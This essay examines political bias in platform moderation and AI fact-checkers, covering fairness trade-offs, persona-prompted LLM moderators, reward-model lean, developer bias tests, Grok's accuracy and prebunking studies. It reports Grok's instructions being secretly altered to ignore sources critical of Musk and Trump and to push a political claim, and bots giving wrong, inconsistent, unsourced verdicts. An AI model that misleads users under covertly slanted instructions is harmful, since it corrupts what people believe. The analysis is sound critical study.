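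If Democratic contributors had caused the gap by flagging their opponents, the requirement for cross-party approval should have shrunk it. A larger number of Republicans on X doesn't explain the gap either, since Democrats had written more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394. It is therefore hard to argue that liberal fact-checkers manufactured the difference in this period.

The 2.3 is less reliable as a measure of how much more often Republicans post falsehoods. The ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers used other ways of guessing people's party. The random sample consisted of posts containing the word "the", so it covers football and recipes as well as politics. If Republicans post more about the subjects that attract notes, they will collect more notes even if their claims are just as likely to be true. The researchers adjusted for topic and number of followers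 when they estimated whether a proposed note would be rated helpful, but that doesn't correct for differences in who attracts notes. Raters can also agree on a note that is wrong. The same cautions apply to gaps in how Grok, X's chatbot, rates Republican and Democratic posts, and to the lean of the sources AI fact-checkers cite.

### How one system can look biased in both directions

Even with perfect data, there would be no single answer to whether a system is biased. Suppose two groups each publish 100,000 posts, of which 2% are false in group A and 6% in group B. The same classifier catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 1% of true ones in each group.

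In group A, the system flags 1,800 of the 2,000 false posts and 980 of the 98,000 true ones, 2,780 in all. In group B, it flags 5,400 false posts and 940 true ones, 6,340 in all. Group B can complain that the system flags it more than twice as often, and group A can complain that 35% of the flags against it are wrong, compared with 15% for group B. Both complaints are accurate, although a true post has the same 1% risk of being flagged in either group.

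An operator might try to satisfy either complaint by treating group B differently. The table compares the options with what happens to group A.

| | False posts caught | True posts wrongly flagged | Posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 1% | 2,780 | 35% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 90% | 1% | 6,340 | 15% |
| Group B, same precision as A | 90% | 3.1% | 8,340 | 35% |
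| Group B, same precision and same number of flags as A | 30% | 1% | 2,780 | 35% |

To match group A's precision while still catching 90% of falsehoods, the system would have to flag 2,000 more of group B's true posts. To also match group A's number of flags, it would have to leave up 70% of group B's false posts.

No cleverer setting avoids this. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false positive rate *f*, the share of a group's posts that the system flags is

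*f* + *b* × (*c* − *f*).

If *c* and *f* are the same for both groups and *b* is not, the flagged shares can match only when *c* equals *f*, and a system with *c* equal to *f* flags true posts as readily as false ones. Precision depends on the ratio of right flags to wrong ones, which is

(*c* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*)).

If error rates are equal, this ratio must also differ between the groups, unless the system never flags a true post. Even a perfect system would sanction group B three times as often, because group B posted three times as many falsehoods. A system can have equal error rates, equal precision and equal sanctions only if both groups post falsehoods at the same rate or the system takes no action.

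Anyone who accuses a platform of bias therefore has to decide what it should equalize between political groups. If the worry is censorship, the best choice is the false positive rate, because it measures the risk that a true post will be removed. Sanctioning both sides equally often would mean punishing one group for true posts or excusing the other's false ones.

All of this assumes the labels are right. Suppose 2,000 of group B's 6,000 "false" posts are true, and the labellers marked them false because of a shared political assumption. The classifier, trained on those labels, flags 1,800 of the 2,000. Wrong flags against group B now number 2,740 out of 6,340, or 43%, and the group's real false positive rate is nearly 3%. The company's own audit uses the same labels, so it will still put these two rates at 15% and 1%, and somebody else has to judge the posts to find the error.

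The Republican-only panel did something like that for news sites, and its ratings are better evidence that the standard isn't slanted than anything the platforms have published about themselves. But the panel rated 60 sites and did not assess Twitter's rules. A company can also slant its standard by writing detailed rules about falsehoods popular on one side and none about those popular on the other, even though each rule might look reasonable on its own.

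### Where a lean can enter

The software can acquire a political lean before any platform uses it. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and others found that language models absorb measurable political leanings from their training text and then treat content about different identity groups differently (cited in Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, 2025). They could also shift a model's politics by training it further on chosen text.

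Bias can also enter through the people who label training examples. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that annotators of several popular hate-speech datasets tended to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to flag such tweets as others. Annotators marked fewer of the tweets as offensive when told which dialect they were in. The study concerned dialect rather than party, but the mechanism would work the same way on a political movement whose slang or irony the annotators don't share. The problem persists in newer models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models judged speakers by dialect even while explicitly rejecting racism.

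An operator can also give a language model a political lean by changing its instructions. Civelli and colleagues tested how much this could matter. They took 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of people and had six open models fill in a political questionnaire while playing each person. For each model, they kept 400 descriptions that produced the most extreme answers. They then had the models play those people while classifying posts and memes as hateful or not.

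Giving the models political characters to play barely changed their overall accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models, was right 78.0% of the time without a character and 78.3% with one. But it labelled 36.7% of 10,000 statements as hateful when playing economically left-wing, socially libertarian characters, and 31.5% when playing right-wing authoritarian ones. The differences were greater in a set of 688 posts attacking political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. When playing a left-wing character, it recognised 65% of the attacks on Democrats and 56% of those on Republicans. When playing a right-wing one, it recognised 49% of the attacks on Democrats and 68% of those on Republicans.

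The two larger text models flagged more attacks on their character's own side and fewer on the other side. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more of everything when it played a left-wing character. The larger models' pattern is more worrying for a moderator, and an operator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed it.

The experiment shows that a few lines of instruction can change which side a system protects without changing its accuracy. Whoever controls the policy prompt, whether a company or a ministry, therefore has that power, and outsiders can rarely read the prompt. But the tests covered only hate speech and used extreme, artificial characters, and no platform is known to instruct its moderator to be a partisan. The experiment also couldn't measure wrongful removals, because none of the 688 posts was acceptable.

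### Training for truth and getting a lean to the left

Chatbot developers also train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers based on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

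People's preferences might explain that, so the researchers tried to remove their influence. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using science questions, facts drawn from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that other AI models had written. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

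One explanation is that left-leaning claims are more often true on some topics. That could account for part of the gap on climate change, where one side's politicians have more often disputed the science. It cannot explain much of the rest, because many political statements concern what a government ought to do, and a model that tracked only facts would not favour either side's answer. Yet the truth-trained models strongly favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions and right-leaning ones on the death penalty and, more weakly, taxation.

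Fulay and colleagues checked two other explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the truth datasets, but it made up only about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed it. The second was style, which was harder to rule out. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a model might learn to penalise such words. The researchers therefore trained a simple model on short runs of words alone. It leaned the same way as the full models on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the lean on that dataset, but it showed no clear relationship on the other three.

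The researchers left the cause open. One plausible explanation is that the models had already learned from web text to associate factual-sounding prose with left-leaning prose, and that training on truth strengthened the association. The test statements might also have contributed, since GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have phrased one side more convincingly. The models were small even for 2024, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and none of them moderated content. Still, the result undermines the common reassurance that a misinformation model trained only on uncontroversial facts will be neutral on controversial questions.

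Political lean also varies by model and task. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models sort 12,000 news articles by political lean, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the models put too many articles in the centre. When asked to write slanted summaries, nearly all did better at left-leaning ones than right-leaning ones. GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time with left-leaning summaries and 61% with right-leaning ones. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether the slant was recognisable, so some of that gap may come from the judge.

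### What developers measure, and what their training changes

American developers have a political reason to work on political bias. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a US executive order of July 2025 aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government but did not make clear how a company could comply. Within four months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published tests of political bias in their chatbots.

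OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic asked about in five ways, from an angry liberal wording through a neutral one to an angry conservative wording. Another model scores the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, and the company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the rate among answers to those who do could be much higher.

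OpenAI found a kind of political lean in its models, as angry liberal questions pulled them further from objectivity than angry conservative ones did. The company left web search out of the test because separate systems find and choose the sources. That is a serious omission for judging a chatbot as a fact-checker, since the choice of sources can decide the verdict.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a different method, which gives a model the same task from opposite political positions and compares how well it does each. A model fails a pair of tasks if it writes a spirited essay for one side and a grudging one for the other. Fortune (2025) reported the first results, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% even-handed, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%.

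Anthropic used its own model to grade the systems for political bias. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether the grader treats a polite evasion as fair.

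Scores on the test have since risen towards the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3% of 1,350 pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1%. Both figures are for the model without the standing instructions about fairness that Anthropic adds in its consumer app.

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argue that tests like Anthropic's miss a subtler kind of bias. A chatbot can help both sides but still add caveats to one side's arguments or demand more proof from that side. In their benchmark, they pair topics such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and gun rights, and have the model argue for and against each. A judge model reads the two answers together and looks for 38 rhetorical techniques of this kind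 to score "sentiment consistency". It also grades each answer separately for helpfulness.

Both scores are needed because a model could be perfectly symmetrical but useless if it hedged everything, or helpful but always slanted if it adopted whatever slant the user asked for. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to do well on both, using about 1,000 prompts. For each training topic, they had another AI write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and they rewarded Qwen most for useful answers that fell midway between the two.

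| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

These are large gains for so little training. They carried over to Anthropic's test, which uses quite different prompts. The judge that produced the first two columns was also not the one used in training. Simply telling a model to be fair did much less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell by about as much. In the table, GPT-5.5 passes nine in ten of Anthropic's pairs yet treats the two sides' arguments quite differently, so one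 fairness score is not enough.

The method has a weakness that matters more for misinformation than for chat. It defines balance as the midpoint between two AI-written answers, so if those answers are lopsided, the midpoint is too. On a factual question, the midpoint may also be wrong. For example, a moderator should not look for a middle position between the claim that an election was stolen and the claim that it was not. Phan and colleagues reply that their training targets only what the two sides contest and leaves consensus positions in place. But someone must still decide which questions are contested, and that again requires choosing a standard.

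None of these tests measures how a moderation system treats true posts from each side. Chatbot developers test essays and answers, platforms do not publish error rates by political group, and the persona experiment used hate speech. An auditor could write pairs of posts that make the same kind of factual claim, one embarrassing to Republicans and the other to Democrats, with equally good evidence for both. If half the pairs were true and half false, the auditor could compare how often the system wrongly flags true posts and misses false ones for each side.

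With written pairs, the auditor knows which side each post helps. Somebody has to sort real posts by side first, and Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest that a language model would classify many partisan posts as centrist, blurring any difference between the sides. The audit would still need real posts, because a system that handles written pairs fairly may do worse on jokes and slang. Judges from both parties would have to decide which real posts were true, and the auditor should publish the cases on which they disagreed.

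## Does an AI fact-checker that removes nothing avoid the problem?

An AI fact-checker answers a question about a post and leaves the post up. If a neighbour doubts the nurse's warning about lead, he can tag Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, and ask whether it is true. He usually gets a reply within a minute or two. The nurse keeps her audience and her account, and the neighbour is free to ignore the answer. But the same model also judges a great many other posts, and people change their minds in response to its answers even when those answers are wrong.

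### From a question to a verdict

The neighbour typed only "is this true?", so the model must first work out from the nurse's post which claim he wants checked. It might pick the claim that the water contains some lead, which is easy to confirm, or the claim that the level is dangerous, which is harder. It then turns the claim into search queries, collects the pages that come back, and weighs them. Its training and instructions lead it to favour some kinds of source over others. Finally, it writes a verdict with reasons.

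For the nurse's post, the search would probably return the water authority's statement and a local news story quoting it, but no independent test. A model that gives most weight to official sources would answer that she is wrong. A more careful model would give the less satisfying but correct answer that nobody has published a test.

Products choose different sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, cited the most credible sources, while OpenAI's GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics. Readers often can't check which sources an assistant used. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Wack and Warren studied a sample of requests that X users made to Grok in January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or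 gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

### Who asks, and about whom

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity's account on X between February and September 2025. A September 2026 revision lowered the count to 1,555,275. Indicator, which covers online deception, reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on X.

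Most of Grok's replies reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes. More than three-quarters of the users asked only once. Grok's influence therefore comes from a huge number of small conversations. They all depend on one model and one set of instructions, so an error in either can affect every conversation.

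Renault and colleagues found that people who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Both groups ask more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rate Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Fact-checkers and Community Notes produce the same pattern. Like the gap in suspensions, it doesn't prove bias or rule it out.

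When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false, and in the remaining third they differed less sharply. Wack and Warren found more agreement in early 2026, when a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. But they excluded claims that Perplexity could not resolve, which probably removed many hard cases.

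Neither Grok nor Perplexity matches human judgment very closely. Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) reports that, in an early version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the September revision, which used 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with the professionals 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3%. By that measure, Grok-3 was about as good as another fact-checker, but the professionals' disagreement means there may be no expert consensus on a typical viral post.

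AI fact-checkers can help speakers by confirming that a doubted post is true, which the other systems seldom do. Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 51.4% of posts true, among the 19,042 on which it gave a clear verdict. Only 8% of professional fact-checkers' published verdicts are "true", and X's rules do not allow a Community Note that confirms a post to appear beneath it. If a published test supported the nurse, an AI fact-checker could be the only system on the platform that would tell her doubters so.

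### How often the verdicts are right

The largest test of models against one fact-checker's archive used models that their makers have since superseded. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released the models in 2024 and early 2025, and they included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1.

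The researchers scored each model with macro F1, on which a perfect score is 1. For each of the six ratings, it combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with the share of claims deserving the rating that the model found, then averages the results. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score but did not help Google's models, which rarely cited anything.

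The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the ones closest to the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models reason well enough and mostly lack the right information. That conclusion is fair, but the test was easy. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the system retrieved six summaries, they included the one for that exact claim 98% of the time, so the task was almost always to find the verdict and copy it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reliably apply an existing expert verdict, but not how well it would judge a claim that no expert has checked, such as the nurse's.

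It also means that whoever assembles the database sets the standard. When OpenAI's models searched the web, the sites they cited tended to be highly credible and to lean left, even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers measured a site's lean by which party's supporters shared it on Twitter, so the result describes the sites' audiences more than their content. The left lean could come from a bias in search or from reliable outlets having more left-leaning readers.

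Later models do better, though the evidence is patchier. *VeriTaS* (2026) tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, including ones that rely on images and video. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with and without web search, and beat two systems built for fact-checking. Claims involving video were the hardest for almost every model. Many models also leaned strongly towards rating claims "Compromised", the adverse verdict. For a fact-checker, that error matters more than its average score because it affects people who posted something true.

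Most other tests from 2026 measure only whether chatbots repeat falsehoods, so a chatbot that called every claim false would get full marks. In one such test, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put ten false claims to 11 chatbots in January, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In another, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots in August on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots debunked most of it and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

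### Wars and other breaking news

A fact-checking model is weakest when nobody has yet published a reliable account. In June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted 353 requests to Grok about the video and 312 answers. Grok confirmed the damage in some answers and denied it in others, sometimes within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited text that was not in the video.

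Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's answers said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance and did so 67 times, though some answers still called the video real. In another case, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real because CNN and other reputable outlets were reporting real strikes on Israel. Those reports were accurate but unrelated to the video. Grok was more careful about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently replying in over 170 answers that it could not verify the story.

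After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, and some posts dismissed genuine footage of it as old material from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, traced key footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok cited Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on its first day and 560 times in 17 languages by the ceasefire. Grok helped to defend true evidence against false doubt, but only because people had already checked it. ASL19, which publishes Factnameh's work, also acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material.

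In February, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions just before it published each of its fact-checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, including Grok and a Gemini model treating a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as genuine. The models often, but not always, corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. Full Fact gives no error rate because it does not report how many questions it asked. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer channel and given the models links to posts instead of the images themselves, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. Both objections are reasonable, but neither explains errors that did not involve images, such as Grok's answer that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

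AI fact-checkers may also weaken the sources they rely on. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the numbers of Community Notes requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop, but caution that it doesn't prove Grok was the cause. If people do ask Grok instead of writing notes, there will be fewer notes to correct Grok's mistakes.

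### What a wrong verdict does to a true claim

A fact-checker that hides nothing can still make people disbelieve what is true. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, 20 true and 20 false. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw human ones and some saw none. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the false headlines but only 3 of the true ones. It marked 4 true headlines as false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13.

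The AI fact-checks did not improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while the human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by nearly 13 points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as partial support.

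That model is now very old, and it had no web search. Readers' attitude to AI was probably not the problem either. Chae and Tewksbury's *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew AI was involved. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones do. When participants knew which bot had answered, reactions to Grok split along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity did not. Accurate AI verdicts therefore help readers, and the remaining danger is inaccurate verdicts.

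In July 2026, He, Horne and Nevo measured both in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1, giving each a political persona and restricting its searches to a list of outlets. One list included the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other included Fox News and Breitbart. In one study, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned each bot about four of them, and then rated the headlines again. In another, 293 people chose one bot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

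| Headline and verdict | Both bots in turn | Own choice of bot |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the bot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the bot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the bot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the bot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it as much as a correct verdict raised it. On these figures, a bot that was wrong about half of true headlines would leave average trust in them roughly unchanged, but it would unfairly boost some true claims over others. These bots did far better, with the left-leaning one labelling 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%.

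Whether the bot shared the user's politics made little difference, except that a politically distant bot raised trust somewhat less in true headlines that went against the user's politics. This gives some hope that facts can cross party lines, but it also suggests that a chatbot whose owner wants to mislead people can persuade those who do not share its slant.

### Who writes the instructions

He and colleagues needed only a persona and a list of outlets to produce a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checker. Both bots stayed mostly accurate, partly because the researchers also told them to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. A company that wanted different verdicts could leave out that instruction.

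This has already happened with Grok. In February 2025, users discovered that it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May 2025, Grok began to mention claims about the persecution of white people in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and promised to publish the instructions and tighten its controls.

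There is no public proof that Musk ordered either change. But the February instruction interfered with fact-checking itself, because it excluded a whole class of evidence about two powerful men, and a single employee put it in place. People noticed the May change because it was clumsy. If somebody had quietly dropped a few newspapers from Grok's preferred sources instead, users would have seen ordinary-looking answers with slightly different conclusions, and few could have detected the change because Grok rarely names its sources.

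An owner's preferences don't fully determine the verdicts, however. A paper by He and colleagues describes Grok as explicitly configured to be "not woke", yet Renault and colleagues found that it rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. The evidence a model finds and what it learned in training limit how much a general instruction about tone or politics can change its answers. An instruction about a particular person or topic can evidently change them much more.

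### Do rival bots keep each other honest?

The best reply to fears about any one owner is that no owner has a monopoly. X users can tag Perplexity as well as Grok, and anyone can open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If one company tampers with its bot, the others will keep giving different answers, and journalists can publish the comparison. Removing posts leaves no such check, because a rival bot can't assess a post that nobody can find.

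This works only as well as people's willingness to ask more than one bot, and convenience discourages that. As the Indian fact-checker Alt News points out, a user who doubts a post on X can tag Grok without leaving the platform. People also prefer a bot that seems to share their views. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 88.8% of liberals took the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. If that holds outside the laboratory, competition will give each side its own fact-checker more often than it exposes errors. Competing bots may also differ in how well they persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) found that among models released to the public in late 2025, Claude was the most persuasive on political questions and Grok the least.

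Competition also fails when rivals make the same mistake, and models that learn from much the same text and search much the same web do not make mistakes independently. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that both Grok and ChatGPT dated the pictures to the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, which PolitiFact found was wrong. Anyone who checked Grok's answer with ChatGPT would have become more certain that Newsom was lying.

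### Control over what people believe

When a chatbot gives a verdict and the post stays up, nobody has censored the speaker in either sense of the word. A government that dictated the chatbot's instructions would come close, but the post would still be visible. The chatbot's owner influences whether other people find the speaker credible. He decides which sources count as evidence and how much evidence a claim needs. He also decides whether to label an untested claim "unverified" or "false", which would decide the nurse's case.

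This power is weaker than removal because readers can still see the post and disagree with the AI, but it is harder to contest. In the European Union, a platform that demotes the nurse's post for breaking a rule must give her an explanation and a way to complain. If a chatbot tells forty of her neighbours that she is wrong, the platform has applied no rule to her, so she has no decision to appeal. She can argue with the bot beneath her own post, but the next person to ask may get a new answer that doesn't take her reply into account.

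A platform that already has a model rating millions of posts could also easily use the ratings to limit how widely it shows them, as Meta used to do with its outside fact-checkers' labels. The fact-checker would then be a classifier with a threshold, and the same calculations that apply to wrongful removals would apply to the posts it wrongly demoted.

Grok's replies on X are public, so DFRLab could count its contradictory answers about one video, and Wack and Warren could measure how rarely it cites a source. Private conversations with a chatbot leave no public record. If the neighbour had asked about the water privately, the nurse would have no way of knowing that a chatbot had assessed her claim, and no researcher could check the assessment.

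## Does prebunking teach people to spot falsehoods or to distrust everything?

Prebunking reaches people before they encounter a claim, whereas a chatbot assesses a claim after someone has made it. Prebunking is the mildest response open to a platform, but people who learn to doubt falsehoods may also start to doubt what is true.

### How a prebunk works

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He reasoned that a belief nobody has attacked is easy to overturn, much as a body that has never been exposed to a virus is easy to infect. A weak attack followed by a good reply should prepare people to resist a stronger one. McGuire worked with "cultural truisms", such as the value of brushing one's teeth, which his subjects had hardly ever heard anyone dispute. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points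 out that his theory presupposes that the original belief is accurate. But the method doesn't require an accurate belief, so people could learn to resist good arguments in the same way.

A modern prebunk has a warning, a weakened example and a refutation. A city worried about rumours might write: "You may soon see posts saying that our tap water is poisonous. They often show a glass of brown water. The colour comes from harmless iron." This prebunk targets a specific claim, so somebody has to know that the claim is false.

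Other prebunks teach people to recognize a manipulation technique. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made 90-second videos about five techniques, including scapegoating, emotionally manipulative language and false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options). The examples were humorous and fictitious, and one came from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers argued that it can be hard to establish what is a fact, but that misinformation keeps reusing the same techniques. People could apply the lesson to a claim that no fact-checker has seen.

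### Measuring discernment and distrust

If people believe fewer false headlines after a prebunk, they may have become better judges or may simply believe less of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of true headlines that people accept and *F* the share of false ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

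*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

D-prime measures how well people tell true headlines from false ones, while *c* rises as they become more sceptical of headlines in general. If a prebunk lowered acceptance of true and false headlines by ten percentage points each, *c* would rise.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 80% | 70% |
| False headlines accepted | 40% | 30% |
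| *d′* | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| *c* | −0.29 | 0.00 |

If prebunking makes people more likely to reject all headlines, a study that tests only false ones would show success, even though people have become no better at telling true from false. The effect is worse outside the laboratory, because most news is true. Suppose a person sees 1,000 headlines, 5% of them false, and prebunking makes her 10 percentage points more likely to reject any headline. She then rejects 95 more true headlines and 5 more false ones. Automated removal has the same problem when violations are rare.

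The gap between acceptance rates for true and false headlines can grow even when someone only becomes more sceptical. Someone who accepts 95% of true headlines and 60% of false ones has a gap of 35 points. If she becomes more sceptical but no better at telling true from false (*d′* is unchanged), she might accept 76% and 24%, a gap of 52 points.

Researchers who collect ratings on a scale can avoid this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots *H* against *F* at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one. A uniform increase in scepticism doesn't change this area.

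### The dispute over games and videos

*Bad News* is a free online game in which players pose as spreaders of misinformation and win followers by using six manipulation techniques. More than a million people have played it, and early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used ROC curves to reanalyse the data on this game and a similar one. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players mostly answered "false" more often to both kinds.

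In one experiment with 198 people, the game *Bad News* increased scepticism by 0.47 standard deviations and the ability to tell true from false by a statistically insignificant 0.09. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, an independent study, found that the game lowered belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones.

One study in the reanalysis was a striking exception: its 1,002 Indian participants improved in discrimination by 0.45. But they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. The improvement disappeared, although a sample that small could have missed a very small one.

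The game's defenders replied with a larger pool of data. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. The improvement in discrimination fits the critics' findings. Seabrooke and colleagues' table of earlier *Bad News* experiments shows estimated gains that are mostly tiny but positive, and pooling can detect effects that single studies miss. The finding on scepticism is harder to reconcile, since most experiments in the same table show a clear rise.

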